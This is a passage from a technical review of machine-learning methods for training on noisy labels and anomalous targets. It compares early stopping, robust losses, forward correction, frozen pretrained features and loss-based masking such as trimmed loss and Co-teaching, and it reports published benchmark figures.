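- w_min and w_max, the smallest and largest sizes of those weights, which set its sensitivity to nuisance features
- g, how far the shift moves those features against the classifier's weights, on average, with heavily weighted features counting for more
- C, the largest margin, meaning the highest score of any input called positive
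- σ, the random spread of the shift in each feature

On average, the shift lowers the score by at least k·w_min·g. The theorem applies if this amount exceeds the largest margin, so that the average shift moves even the positive input farthest from the boundary across it. The denominator accounts for random variation around that average.

Suppose every nuisance weight is 0.1, the shift moves each feature by 0.5 in the harmful direction, the largest margin is 2 and σ is 1. With 25 nuisance features, the score falls by 1.25 on average, which is less than the largest margin, so the theorem does not guarantee that any answers change. At least 22% of positive answers change with 50 features, and at least 98.9% change with 100.

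Label noise matters even though it does not appear in the formula. Signal features cannot explain a wrong label, so a classifier that fits one must put weight on nuisance features. Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for the smallest-weight linear model that fits all its noisy targets. Their proof shows only that at least one nuisance weight becomes large, but the theorem requires every nuisance weight in use to exceed w_min, and they rely on simulations to support that stronger condition.

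The simulated inputs had one signal feature and 299 nuisance features, and 20% of the training labels were flipped. More training data raised in-distribution accuracy with or without noise. It raised out-of-distribution accuracy when the labels were clean but lowered that accuracy when they were noisy. A larger noisy dataset has more wrong labels, which the classifier fit by using more nuisance features and weighting them more heavily.

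This result depends on an unusually damaging shift. Sanyal and colleagues computed it from each trained classifier, moving nuisance features by 0.25 on average against the sign of their weights. The more total weight a classifier put on nuisance features, the harder its test became. When they turned the shift away from this worst direction, the relation stayed negative up to about 45 degrees and became positive towards 90. A random direction in 299 dimensions is usually about 85 to 95 degrees from the worst one, so an arbitrary shift would probably do little harm. The danger is greater when the shift systematically opposes what the model has learned, as when a network relies on colour or region and that feature no longer predicts the label in the test data.

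Sanyal and colleagues did not test masking. A mask that removed the wrong labels would presumably help, because the network would no longer need to memorise them. But a mask could do harm by dropping correctly labelled images that break the planted link, which are the best evidence in the training data against the shortcut. The paper's comparison also does not isolate the effect of interpolation, because some of the networks that did not interpolate were narrower, more strongly regularised or stopped early.

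### Why noise can make a shortcut more attractive

Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, explain the connection between noise and shortcuts by counting the examples that a classifier must memorise. Take n training examples with two classes, where noise flips a share τ of the labels. A shortcut, such as the background of a photograph, agrees with the true label in a share q of cases. A classifier that uses the real feature has to memorise only the flipped labels, nτ in all. One that uses the shortcut has to memorise n[1 − q + (2q − 1)τ] examples. The difference is the real feature's advantage:

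n(1 − q)(1 − 2τ)

For 1,000 examples and a shortcut that agrees 90% of the time, the counts are:

| Flipped labels | To memorise, using the real feature | To memorise, using the shortcut | Advantage of the real feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 100 | 180 | 80 |
| 25% | 250 | 300 | 50 |
| 40% | 400 | 420 | 20 |

In a linear classifier with far more parameters than examples, each memorised example adds roughly the same amount to the squared size of the weights, and gradient descent favours solutions with small weights. A classifier that relies on a simple shortcut starts with smaller weights than one that relies on the real feature, but it has to memorise more examples. Qiao and Low prove that the shortcut classifier has the smaller total squared size when this initial difference exceeds the amount added by the extra memorised examples. Noise reduces the number of extra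 examples, so a smaller initial difference is enough. The theorem compares only classifiers that rely entirely on the shortcut or entirely on the real feature, although a trained classifier can mix the two.

On Colored MNIST, Qiao and Low trained convolutional networks on two groups of images in which colour agreed with the label 90% and 80% of the time, then tested them on images in which it agreed only 10% of the time. Test accuracy was 97.1% with clean training labels, 89.2% with 5% noise, 77.8% with 10% and 39.5% with 25%. Random errors alone would pull a two-class network's accuracy towards 50%, so 39.5% is strong evidence that the network was relying on colour.

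At 25% noise, the network fitted 74.5% of the wrong labels. A network trained with invariant risk minimisation, which penalises patterns that hold in only some groups of the training data, fitted 26.8% of them and reached 73.2% test accuracy. This is consistent with memorisation driving the damage, but the method also directly discourages the use of colour.

Tests on photographs gave much less support to the idea that noise mainly strengthens shortcuts. In the Waterbirds dataset, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background usually matches the type of bird, so a model can use it as a shortcut. If noise mainly strengthened this shortcut, accuracy should fall most for birds on mismatched backgrounds, which usually make up the worst-scoring group.

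| Waterbirds test accuracy | Clean labels | 10% noise | 25% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 91.9% | 63.6% | 50.3% |
| Worst group | 86.7% | 61.4% | 48.8% |

Average performance fell slightly more than worst-group performance, so the noise did a great deal of damage without any sign that the shortcut caused it. Invariant risk minimisation did no better than ordinary training here. Qiao and Low suggest that real shortcuts may be harder to learn than colour, and that networks pretrained on ImageNet need fewer training steps and so memorise less.

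They also tested networks on kinds of images missing from training, such as sketches when the training images were photographs, paintings and cartoons. Across four image collections, raising the label noise from 10% to 25% lowered accuracy by 3.1 to 7.5 percentage points, so an unfamiliar test set does not by itself make label noise catastrophic.

In Qiao and Low's simulation, more data reduced every test error despite the noise. This differs from Sanyal and colleagues' result because the two simulations test different shifts. Qiao and Low test on groups where the shortcut fails and leave the nuisance features unchanged, so extra examples help the classifier find the real feature. Sanyal and colleagues shift the nuisance features, so the weights that memorise errors directly harm the classifier's predictions. More data is therefore a sensible remedy for a known shortcut, but it does not guarantee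 robustness to every shift.

### Anomalous targets in forecasting

In forecasting, the damage from anomalous targets is harder to separate from the damage from anomalous inputs. A model that predicts the next reading from the previous 16 uses each reading once as a target and then as an input to the next 16 predictions. If a random 10% of readings are anomalous, about 81% of input windows contain at least one. Masking an anomalous reading as a target still leaves it in the 16 input windows that include it.

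Ekstrand, Taghiyarrenani and Nowaczyk (2025), in *Contrastive Time-Series Forecasting with Anomalies*, injected surges that rise quickly and then fade. Some affected only the inputs, and others continued into the values to be predicted. In their main experiments, they trained on clean data and put surges only in the test data, so none of the damage in those experiments came from anomalous training targets.

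A smaller set of results instead has surges in the training data and clean tests. On road-traffic data, the mean absolute error of the paper's own method was 0.1545 after clean training, 0.1633 with surges in the inputs, and 0.1824 with surges in both inputs and targets. The last two figures don't isolate the effect of the targets, because the input-only surges began in the first half of the window and the others began near its end. The difference between them, about two thirds of the total increase, may partly reflect this change in timing.

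In *RobustTSF*, Cheng, Wen and colleagues (2024) contaminated inputs alone and found that anomalies near the end of the window, next to the value being predicted, did much more harm than earlier ones. They also contaminated targets alone, so their study is the better guide to the effect of anomalous targets. The table gives the mean absolute error on clean traffic data after they replaced 10% of the relevant training readings with a constant, such as a failed sensor might produce.

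| Contaminated training data | Trained on squared error | Trained on absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.196 | 0.194 |
| Targets only | 0.249 | 0.206 |
| Inputs and targets | 0.268 | 0.266 |

With squared error, contaminating the targets alone produced about three quarters of the increase produced by contaminating both. With absolute error, which limits the influence of large residuals, it produced about one sixth. These shares are rough because the effects of the two kinds of damage may not add up, and each figure comes from the epoch that did best on the test set. Still, masking the targets had much more potential to help under squared error.

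The direction of the errors also mattered. When Cheng and colleagues corrupted 10% of the targets with large random errors that averaged zero, squared-error training gave 0.204, close to the clean result.

Training on anomalous targets can also improve forecasts when similar events return, though it can make forecasts worse under normal conditions. Ekstrand and colleagues fine-tuned a model of cash withdrawals on surges that continued into the targets. Its error on data with such surges fell from 0.369 to 0.289, but its error on normal data rose from 0.232 to 0.504.

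### When to act

Acting may mean correcting labels, stopping training earlier, changing the loss or masking. The following thresholds are rough judgements from these experiments.

| Targets and training | New data like the training data | Data expected to shift |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread label errors, many correct labels, training stops before memorisation | Usually tolerate them, even at high rates | Check accuracy on examples where any known shortcut fails |
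| The same errors, with a network trained until it fits them | Act at around 20%, or sooner if accuracy falls late in training | Act at around 5% if a simple shortcut may fail |
| Label errors concentrated on one wrong class | Act well before the wrong label is as common as the right one | Act at least as early |
| Numerical errors that average zero | Usually tolerate them if data are plentiful | Check on shifted examples |
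| Large numerical errors in one direction, trained on squared error | Act even at 1% | Act even at 1% |
| Rare but real events | Keep them | Keep them if similar events may return |

With numerical targets, squared error and plenty of data, predictions shift by about the fraction of targets that are wrong times the average error in those targets. For example, if clerks add a zero to the end of a random 1% of house prices, each of those prices is too high by nine times its true value, and predictions rise by about 9%.

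A larger network often loses less accuracy to noise on familiar data, but it can also memorise more wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues found that higher accuracy on familiar data went with lower accuracy on shifted data, but only among networks that had fitted all the wrong labels. A large network with a good validation score therefore still needs a test on shifted data if its labels are noisy and its training data contain a shortcut.

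## Remedies that keep every target in the loss

Loss masking requires deciding which targets are wrong, and each mistake discards a good target or keeps a wrong one. Several simpler remedies avoid this decision by keeping every target in the loss, so masking is worth the extra effort only if it works better than they do.

### Early stopping

If a network learns the correct labels before it memorises the wrong ones, the simplest remedy is to stop training in between. Baygorrea and Gomes's perceptron, for example, was much more accurate at its best epoch than at its last. The usual way to find the best epoch is to track accuracy on validation data, but annotators who mislabel training images will have mislabelled validation images too.

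With uniform mislabelling, this does little harm. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, show that with c classes and a noise rate τ, accuracy against the noisy labels is a linear function of true accuracy:

noisy accuracy = (1 − cτ/(c − 1)) × true accuracy + τ/(c − 1)

With ten classes and 40% noise, a network that is 90% accurate scores 54.4% against the noisy labels, and one that is 80% accurate scores 48.9%. Both scores are far below the true accuracy, but the more accurate network still scores higher, so the best epoch still has the best score if the validation set is large enough. This ordering holds for noise rates below (c − 1)/c, where c is the number of classes, or 90% for ten classes. The gap between scores shrinks as noise rises, however. At 80% noise, a ten-point difference in true accuracy changes the score by only 1.1 points, which a small validation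 set may not be enough to detect.

Toner and Storkey prove that no other kind of noise offers this guarantee for all models and data. In practice, the method worked more widely. Toner and Storkey trained networks on ten noisy datasets with six loss functions, stopped when noisy validation accuracy had not improved for ten epochs, and kept the best version. In 93% of these settings, the result was as good as with clean validation labels, allowing for the spread over three runs. Stopping early beat training to the end in 75% of settings. For cross-entropy on noisy MNIST, accuracy was 88.4% with early stopping and 34.2% after training to the end.

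Early stopping sometimes reduced accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with label errors between particular classes, one loss function reached 84.6% with early stopping and 89.6% without it. Using clean validation labels to decide when to stop raised accuracy only to 85.4%, so the noisy validation labels were not the main problem. The ten-epoch wait before stopping was probably too short. Training for the full run and keeping the best checkpoint avoids this problem but takes more computation.

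The method also needs the true class to remain the most common label for every kind of input. If annotators call most wolves "dog", a network that does the same will get the best validation score. On MNIST with class-specific errors, this condition fails above 33% noise, and stopping on noisy labels began to give different results from stopping on clean labels at exactly that point. The method also does not work for every kind of model. When Toner and Storkey used noisy accuracy to choose the depth of a decision tree under 42% pair noise, they lost 18 points of true accuracy. For a neural network on the same data, noisy and true accuracy peaked almost together, and their theory does not explain why.

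Early stopping has more trouble with numerical errors that all go in one direction. If clerks add zeros to some training prices, they add them to validation prices as well, so under squared error a model that predicts too high will look better than an accurate one. Early stopping also loses whatever the network would have learned later from correct but difficult targets.

### Robust losses as soft masks

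Robust losses keep every target in training but reduce the influence of those the network fits badly. The table compares how strongly four losses raise the observed label's score when the network gives that label probability p. Generalised cross-entropy is (1 − p^q)/q, here with q = 0.7. Absolute error, summed over the classes, is 2(1 − p). The Huber loss is half the squared residual up to a threshold and grows linearly beyond it. It is meant for numerical targets, but the table applies it to the gap 1 − p with a threshold of 1.

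| Loss | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.990 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| Absolute error | 0.020 | 0.500 | 0.180 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 0.039 | 0.308 | 0.093 |
| Huber | 0.010 | 0.125 | 0.009 |

Cross-entropy produces its largest gradients on labels to which the network gives a low probability, and late in training these labels are often wrong. Generalised cross-entropy and absolute error produce much smaller gradients on them. According to the formulas in *Enhancing Noise-Robust Losses for Large-Scale Noisy Data Learning* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2023), generalised cross-entropy multiplies each target's cross-entropy gradient by p^q and absolute error multiplies it by 2p, where p is the probability the network gives the label. The factor p^q is a soft mask, a weight between 0 and 1 that changes with the network's prediction. At q = 0.7, a label with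 probability 0.01 keeps 4% of its cross-entropy gradient and a label with probability 0.9 keeps 93%.

For numerical targets, these losses limit an outlier's push without removing it. House F has a residual of 2,520, and a Huber loss with a threshold of 50 reduces its push to 50, or 2% of what half the squared error would give. Absolute error gives every house the same size of push. It also trains the network to predict the median instead of the average. For nine targets of 1 and one of 11, the best constant prediction falls from 2 to 1, which helps only if the 11 is an error.

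A soft mask can also give correct labels too little weight. An untrained network with K classes gives each label a probability of about 1/K, so at q = 0.7 the starting weight is about 0.20 for 10 classes, 0.04 for 100 and 0.008 for 1,000. Staats and colleagues found that on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, networks trained with absolute error reached only 6.8% accuracy without added noise, compared with 75.9% for cross-entropy. On WebVision, a collection of web images in 1,000 classes, generalised cross-entropy reached 13.3% and cross-entropy 62.6%.

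The first remedy is to choose q from the number of classes. Lowering q to about 0.48 for 1,000 classes restores a starting weight near 0.04. With parameters recalculated this way, generalised cross-entropy reached 64.9% accuracy on WebVision. The second remedy is to add a constant to the observed label's score during training, which raises p for right and wrong labels alike. A constant of 3 raised the accuracy of training with absolute error to 76.5% on clean CIFAR-100. With 40% of the labels replaced at random, the same constant gave 44.2%, slightly below cross-entropy's 46.5%, because the network was again fitting the noise. A constant of 1.5 gave 55.7%.

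### Early-learning regularisation

Liu and colleagues use the network's own earlier predictions to counteract wrong labels. For each example i they keep a running average tᵢ of the class probabilities pᵢ that the network has produced so far, updated as t ← βt + (1 − β)p. They then add a term to the cross-entropy loss:

L = cross-entropy + (λ/n) Σ log(1 − ⟨pᵢ, tᵢ⟩)

Here ⟨p, t⟩ multiplies the two probabilities for each class and adds up the results, and λ sets the strength of the term. The term falls as the current prediction agrees more closely with the earlier ones. The gradient for the score of class c becomes

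p_c − y_c + λg_c, where g_c = p_c/(1 − ⟨p, t⟩) × Σₖ (tₖ − t_c)pₖ

and y_c is 1 for the observed label and 0 for the others.

Suppose there are two classes, and a photograph of a dog has the label "cat". The network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9, and its running average is also 0.9. Then ⟨p, t⟩ is 0.82 and g for "dog" is −0.4. Cross-entropy contributes +0.9 to the gradient, which would lower the dog score. With λ = 2, the added term contributes −0.8, which reduces the total to +0.1. If the label is "dog", cross-entropy contributes only −0.1, because the network already fits the label, and the added term brings the total to −0.9. Under cross-entropy alone, the wrong label would produce a gradient nine times as large as the correct label would, and the added term reverses that ratio.

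Liu and colleagues compared the method with other losses at 40% noise. In the asymmetric case, annotators' errors follow fixed confusions between classes.

| Test accuracy | Cross-entropy | Generalised cross-entropy | Early-learning regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 81.9% | 87.1% | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric | 80.1% | 76.7% | 90.1% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric | 48.2% | 61.8% | 68.3% |
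| CIFAR-100, asymmetric | 42.7% | 47.2% | 73.3% |

The advantage is largest for asymmetric noise. A network may give a plausible wrong label a fairly high probability, and generalised cross-entropy then keeps most of the gradient from that label.

The method stores one probability per class for every training example, which takes about 4 gigabytes for a million images and 1,000 classes at four bytes per probability. It also depends on the early predictions being right. In a task such as modular addition, where Liu and Lu's networks fitted wrong answers first, the running average would preserve the errors.

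### Correcting for known confusion rates

Forward correction uses the rates at which annotators confuse each pair of classes, which an audit can measure. It puts those rates into a matrix T and multiplies the network's predicted probabilities by T before computing the loss. The network still predicts the true class, and T converts that into a prediction of the annotator's label. With the right T and unlimited data, the network that predicts the true class probabilities has the lowest loss.

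Real training sets are finite, and Toner and Storkey (2023), in *Label Noise: Correcting the Forward-Correction*, show why that matters. Take two classes that can be told apart perfectly, with 40% of the labels flipped. A network that is certain of the true class predicts the observed label with probability 0.6 if the label is correct and 0.4 if it is wrong. Its average loss is

−0.6 log 0.6 − 0.4 log 0.4 ≈ 0.673

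But the network can still lower its training loss by memorising the labels. If it confidently predicts the observed class for every example, including the mislabelled ones, each label gets probability 0.6 and the loss falls to −log 0.6 ≈ 0.511. Correction does slow memorisation, because at p = 0.01 the push towards a wrong label is about 0.005, compared with 0.99 under plain cross-entropy.

The 2024 experiments on early stopping, which included forward correction with the true confusion rates, show the consequence. On noisy MNIST, training to the end gave 34.2% accuracy with cross-entropy and 86.8% with the corrected loss. Adding early stopping raised accuracy with the corrected loss to 92.5%. The 2023 paper proposes a different safeguard, training on |L − B|, where L is the average loss of a batch and B is the lowest loss an honest predictor could expect (0.673 in the example). Once L drops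 below B, the gradient changes sign and training moves the loss back up. If the true classes are clearly separable, calculating B needs only an estimate of the average noise rate.

The confusion rates are often hard to estimate. A hundred classes have 9,900 possible confusions, and most will be too rare to measure in a small audit. In Liu and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-100 with 40% symmetric noise, forward correction scored 31.1%, while uncorrected cross-entropy scored 48.2%. A single matrix of confusion rates also cannot describe errors that depend on the image.

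### Ignoring the noise

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise: Ignorance Is Bliss*, argue for training as if every label were correct. They call a problem immune to noise if, for every input, the most likely noisy label is also the most likely true label. Early stopping needs the same condition. If each input has only one possible true class, immunity requires annotators to choose that class more often than any other. With ten classes, nearly 90% of the labels can then be wrong. If some inputs are ambiguous even to a perfect observer, only uniform noise guarantees immunity, because any bias among the wrong labels could change which label is most likely when two classes are nearly tied.

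Immunity alone does not show how much data a classifier needs. For this Zhu and colleagues define relative signal strength, which compares the lead of the most likely label over its rivals in the noisy and the true probabilities. If a photograph is certainly a dog, and annotators label such photographs "dog" 60% of the time, "cat" 30% and "fox" 10%, the lead over the nearest rival shrinks from 1 to 0.3, and the signal strength is 0.3. Where the most likely noisy label is wrong, it is zero. For any threshold κ above zero:

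excess true error ≤ share of inputs with signal strength at most κ + (excess noisy error)/κ

Zhu and colleagues prove that in the worst case, no method that sees only noisy labels can achieve much lower excess error than one that ignores the noise. Excess error is how much more often a classifier errs than the best possible one. But their guarantee for ignoring the noise assumes a classifier of limited complexity, and a large network can memorise the incorrect labels.

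In practice, they therefore learn features without the labels, freeze them, and train only a linear classifier on the noisy labels. They tested this on CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, which pair the CIFAR images with labels from human annotators. In the worst CIFAR-10N set, 40% of the labels are wrong. ProMix and DivideMix, the two comparison methods in the table, select labels that are probably correct.

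| Method | CIFAR-10N, worst labels | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on DINOv2 features | 95.7% | 83.2% |
| Linear classifier on features learned from unlabelled CIFAR images | 87.8% | 58.0% |
| ProMix | 96.3% | 73.8% |
| DivideMix | 92.6% | 71.1% |

The strong results depend on DINOv2, a vision model pretrained on a large outside collection of images. With features learned from the CIFAR images alone, ignoring the noise did worse than both selection methods. The experiment is good evidence for using pretrained features, but it does not show that selection is useless.

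Freezing those features was essential. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned all of a smaller DINOv2 model, accuracy rose from 96.1% to 98.2% with clean labels but fell from 91.1% to 67.4% with the worst human labels. Adding a robust loss or early-learning regularisation to the linear classifier changed its accuracy with those labels by less than one point.

A linear classifier can also overfit noisy labels. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, trained one on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with 1,280 pretrained features each. With a default penalty on large weights, accuracy dropped from 88.8% on clean labels to 49.0% with 40% label noise. Choosing the penalty using 1,000 clean validation labels raised accuracy to 85.9%, even though this left only 4,000 images for training.

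### How these remedies compare with selection

The most direct test is a large medical comparison, *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025), which trained networks to sort pathology images into nine tissue types. The table gives test accuracy at the epoch with the highest accuracy on noisy validation labels, so every method in it uses early stopping. Symmetric cross-entropy is a robust loss, VolMinNet estimates the confusion rates from the noisy data, and Co-teaching trains two networks that pick low-loss examples for each other.

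| Method | 20% uniform | 50% uniform | 20% image-dependent | 50% image-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 91.3% | 93.0% | 93.4% | 76.3% |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 94.4% | 94.3% | 95.1% | 90.4% |
| VolMinNet | 96.0% | 92.8% | 90.8% | 72.2% |
| Co-teaching | 89.6% | 87.7% | 90.3% | 89.6% |
| DivideMix | 93.9% | 90.2% | 92.9% | 88.4% |

The robust loss scored higher than both selection methods in every column, although some of the gaps are within the variation between runs. Plain cross-entropy also did well until half the labels were wrong in ways that depended on the image.

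Selection had a clear advantage when training ran to the end. At 50% image-dependent noise, average accuracy over the last few epochs was 56.2% for symmetric cross-entropy, 86.5% for Co-teaching and 82.4% for DivideMix. A mask is most useful when the network has to train for a long time, for instance to learn difficult cases, and would otherwise memorise the errors.

The kind of noise can change how the methods rank. Li and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Small-Loss*, classified skin lesions from frozen DINOv2 features and averaged accuracy over the eight diagnoses. At 40% uniform noise, early-learning regularisation reached 55.6%, while a method that keeps only labels matching a simpler classifier's prediction reached 51.9%. When the errors confused similar diagnoses, the selection method was ahead, with 56.7% against 53.3%. Co-teaching fell to 35.1%, below the 53.6% of plain cross-entropy, because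 it stopped recognising three rare diagnoses. A linear classifier trained with no correction for the noise was weak in both cases, at 40.9% and 48.1%. Even with clean labels it reached only 62.2%, so these features suit skin lesions much less well than CIFAR images.

The evidence for selection is weaker on shifted data. In *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025), classifiers trained on a network's intermediate features with all the noisy labels reached 83.2% out-of-distribution accuracy. Treating the images with suspect labels as unlabelled data raised this to 85.2%. Such semi-supervised methods need a reasonable number of labels, and *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator* (2025) found that they did poorly when most examples had none.

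### When to go on to masking

For class labels, a good starting point is to train with a robust loss and keep the checkpoint with the best accuracy on noisy validation labels. If good pretrained features exist, a linear classifier with a tuned weight penalty is also worth trying. For numerical targets with occasional large errors, a Huber loss is a good starting point. The next step is to check a few hundred training targets by hand and compare them with the model's predictions.

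Masking is the next step if the model still reproduces many of the wrong targets, or if training has to stop before the model has learned the difficult correct ones. It also requires some way to tell the wrong targets from the difficult correct ones. If most of the labels for a kind of input are wrong in the same way, the network learns the error as a rule, and the wrong labels have the lowest loss. A mask that removes high-loss targets would then remove the correct labels, so evidence of which labels are wrong has to come from elsewhere, such as a second annotator or the original records.

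## Masking targets by their loss

If a network learns correct labels before it memorises wrong ones, a high loss early in training suggests that a label is wrong. Small-loss selection uses this to build a mask in five steps:

1. Train on all the targets for a short warm-up.
2. Compute the current loss of each target.
3. Mask the targets with the highest losses.
4. Update the network on the rest.
5. Go back to step 2, so that a masked target can return if its loss falls.

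In the two-patch model, the losses perfectly separate correct labels from wrong ones at the end of stage one. In modular addition, networks fitted the wrong answers first, so masking high-loss targets would tend to remove the correct answers.

### From trimmed squares to trimmed training

The idea is older than deep learning. In 1984 the statistician Peter Rousseeuw proposed least trimmed squares, which chooses the parameters and a subset of h targets together to minimize the sum of squared residuals over that subset. With the seven house sales and h = 6, it leaves out house F, the typing error, and fits the other six exactly, including the mansion.

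Trying every subset quickly becomes impractical, since there are about 17 trillion ways to leave out 10 of 100 targets. Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, use a faster method that works with any loss. They pick the share α of targets with the lowest current loss, retrain on those, and repeat. For linear models with enough correct targets, they prove that each round at least halves the distance to the correct parameters, apart from an error caused by random noise in the targets. This error does not vanish with more data. The proof requires α to be smaller than the share of correct targets.

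They also tested the method on CIFAR-10, restarting the network from random weights in each round and stopping the first four rounds early. They set α five percentage points below the true share of correct labels.

| Wrong labels | No mask | Trimmed loss | Oracle mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, pair noise | 80.2% | 89.3% | 91.3% |
| 40%, pair noise | 62.0% | 81.0% | 90.1% |
| 30%, random | 73.6% | 88.2% | 90.7% |
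| 50%, random | 64.7% | 82.5% | 89.3% |
| 70%, random | 49.6% | 64.7% | 85.8% |

With 30% random errors, trimming achieved 85% of the oracle mask's improvement. With 70% random errors, it achieved 42%, because a network trained on mostly wrong labels gives a poorer ranking. Repeating the selection raised accuracy on a small sample of MNIST with 40% pair noise, from 66.7% without a mask to 74.3% after one round and 85.0% after five.

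Shen and Sanghavi also tried the method on a backdoor attack, in which an attacker adds watermarked images with false labels to the training data. Networks trained without the method assigned the attacker's label to 96% to 98% of watermarked test images. Trimming 2% of the training data reduced this to between 0.1% and 1.3%. The method worked poorly without early stopping, because by the end of training the network had fitted the watermarked images and their losses were low.

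### Co-teaching

A network that selects its own training data can reinforce its errors. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) therefore trains two networks with the same design but different random starting weights. In each batch, each network selects the examples on which its loss is lowest, and the other network updates on those examples.

The share of each batch that they keep falls as training goes on:

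R(T) = 1 − τ × min(T/T_k, 1)

Here T is the epoch, τ is the final drop rate (usually the assumed noise rate), and T_k is the epoch at which the drop rate reaches τ. The schedule starts by keeping every example because the networks have memorised little and need the data to learn from. With τ = 40% and T_k = 10, the networks keep 80% of each batch at epoch 5 and 60% from epoch 10 onward. In a batch of eight, those shares are 6.4 and 4.8 examples, which the algorithm rounds up to seven and five.

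Take an invented batch at epoch 10:

| Photograph | Label | Loss, network A | Loss, network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | Correct | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | Correct | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 4 | Correct | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 5 | Correct, but a hard picture | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 6 | Wrong | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 7 | Wrong | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 8 | Wrong | 3.1 | 3.4 |

Network A picks photographs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and photograph 6 has a wrong label. Network B picks photographs 1 to 5, which are all labelled correctly. Network A then trains on B's picks, so it doesn't strengthen its own mistake about photograph 6. Network B trains on A's picks and takes a step towards the wrong label, but its loss on photograph 6 starts high, at 2.6, so it may still leave the photograph out next time. With the same losses at epoch 5, each network would keep seven photographs and drop only number 8.

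The original tests compared Co-teaching with ordinary training, forward correction using estimated confusion rates, and MentorNet, which selects examples using a single network's losses. The table gives average test accuracy over the last 10 of 200 epochs.

| Dataset and noise | Ordinary | Forward correction | MentorNet | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% uniform | 76.3% | 84.6% | 80.8% | 82.3% |
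| CIFAR-10, 50% uniform | 48.9% | 59.8% | 71.1% | 74.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 45% pair | 49.5% | 6.6% | 58.1% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% uniform | 47.6% | 61.9% | 52.1% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 50% uniform | 25.2% | 41.0% | 39.0% | 41.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 45% pair | 32.0% | 1.6% | 31.6% | 34.8% |

Exchanging selected examples between networks helped most under pair noise on CIFAR-10, where Co-teaching beat MentorNet by 14 points. Forward correction beat Co-teaching when only 20% of the labels were wrong. All these scores come from the end of training, when an ordinary network has had time to memorise the wrong labels, so they make selection look better than a comparison with early stopping would.

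### Choosing how many targets to drop

Co-teaching requires the noise rate, and Bo Han and colleagues gave it the true rate. They also tried final drop rates above and below the true rate on MNIST.

| Noise | Half the noise rate | The noise rate | 1.25 times | 1.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% uniform | 94.9% | 97.3% | 98.9% | 99.4% |
| 50% uniform | 75.9% | 91.3% | 98.6% | 79.4% |
| 45% pair | 66.7% | 87.6% | 97.9% | 69.5% |

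Dropping exactly the share of wrong labels was never the best choice. One reason is that the ranking is imperfect, so some wrong labels fall just below the cutoff. Another is that the number of wrong labels varies between batches. At 40% noise, 41% of batches of eight contain more than three wrong labels, so a mask that always drops three would keep at least one of them even with a perfect ranking. Dropping too much, however, leaves little data to train on. At 50% noise, dropping 1.5 times the noise rate leaves only a quarter of each batch.

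The best schedule also varies between datasets. *Searching to Exploit Memorization Effect in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2020) found that randomly chosen schedules were only slightly better than ordinary training. Its method searches for a schedule automatically and allows the share of kept targets to rise again late in training. The search requires many training runs and a validation set with correct labels. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) notes that leading small-loss methods still mostly rely on a ratio that a person sets.

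A mixture model can estimate the cut from the losses themselves. DivideMix, for example, assumes that each loss comes from one of two bell curves, a low one for correct labels and a high one for wrong labels. It fits the curves to all the losses and computes the probability that a loss ℓ belongs to the low curve:

P(low | ℓ) = π₁f₁(ℓ) / [π₁f₁(ℓ) + π₂f₂(ℓ)]

Here f₁ and f₂ are the low and high curves, and π₁ and π₂ are the shares of targets in each. Suppose the curves are centred at 0.5 and 2.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 60% of targets are in the low group. The probability is then one half at a loss of about 1.55, and a mask with that cutoff drops about 2% of the correct labels and keeps about 3% of the wrong ones. But fitting two curves usually produces two groups even when every label is correct, and the groups then separate easy examples from hard ones.

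A third option is to set a separate loss threshold for each class. Rare classes often have higher losses because the network has seen few examples of them, so a single threshold can remove most of a rare class. Ma and colleagues added class-specific thresholds, label smoothing (slightly softened targets) and a regularisation term to semi-supervised methods for medical images. The combination improved results on datasets with real annotation errors, but this does not show how much the thresholds contributed.

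### When hard and wrong targets look alike

All three ways of setting the cut have trouble when hard examples with correct labels have the same losses as mislabelled examples. Suppose that of 1,000 photographs, 500 have correct labels and low losses, 100 have correct labels but are hard, and 400 have wrong labels. The hard and mislabelled photographs both have high losses, with the same distribution.

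- **Known noise rate.** The mask drops 400 of the 500 high-loss photographs. On average these are 320 wrong labels and 80 hard but correct ones, so 80 wrong labels remain in training.
- **Two-part mixture.** The mask finds 500 low losses and 500 high ones and drops the whole high group. All the wrong labels go, and so do all 100 hard photographs.
- **A cut for each class.** Suppose all the hard photographs are labelled "fox", along with 40 of the mislabelled ones, and somebody knows these numbers. Dropping 40 high-loss photographs from the fox class removes about 29 hard but correct ones and 11 wrong ones. This keeps 71 hard photographs but also leaves 29 wrong labels.

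Moving the threshold cannot solve this problem, because the loss alone cannot separate the two groups. Pan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking*, found the same kind of overlap in the noisiest human labels of CIFAR-10N. Some correctly labelled dogs had average losses above 1.2 over the first 30 epochs, as did many cats labelled "dog".

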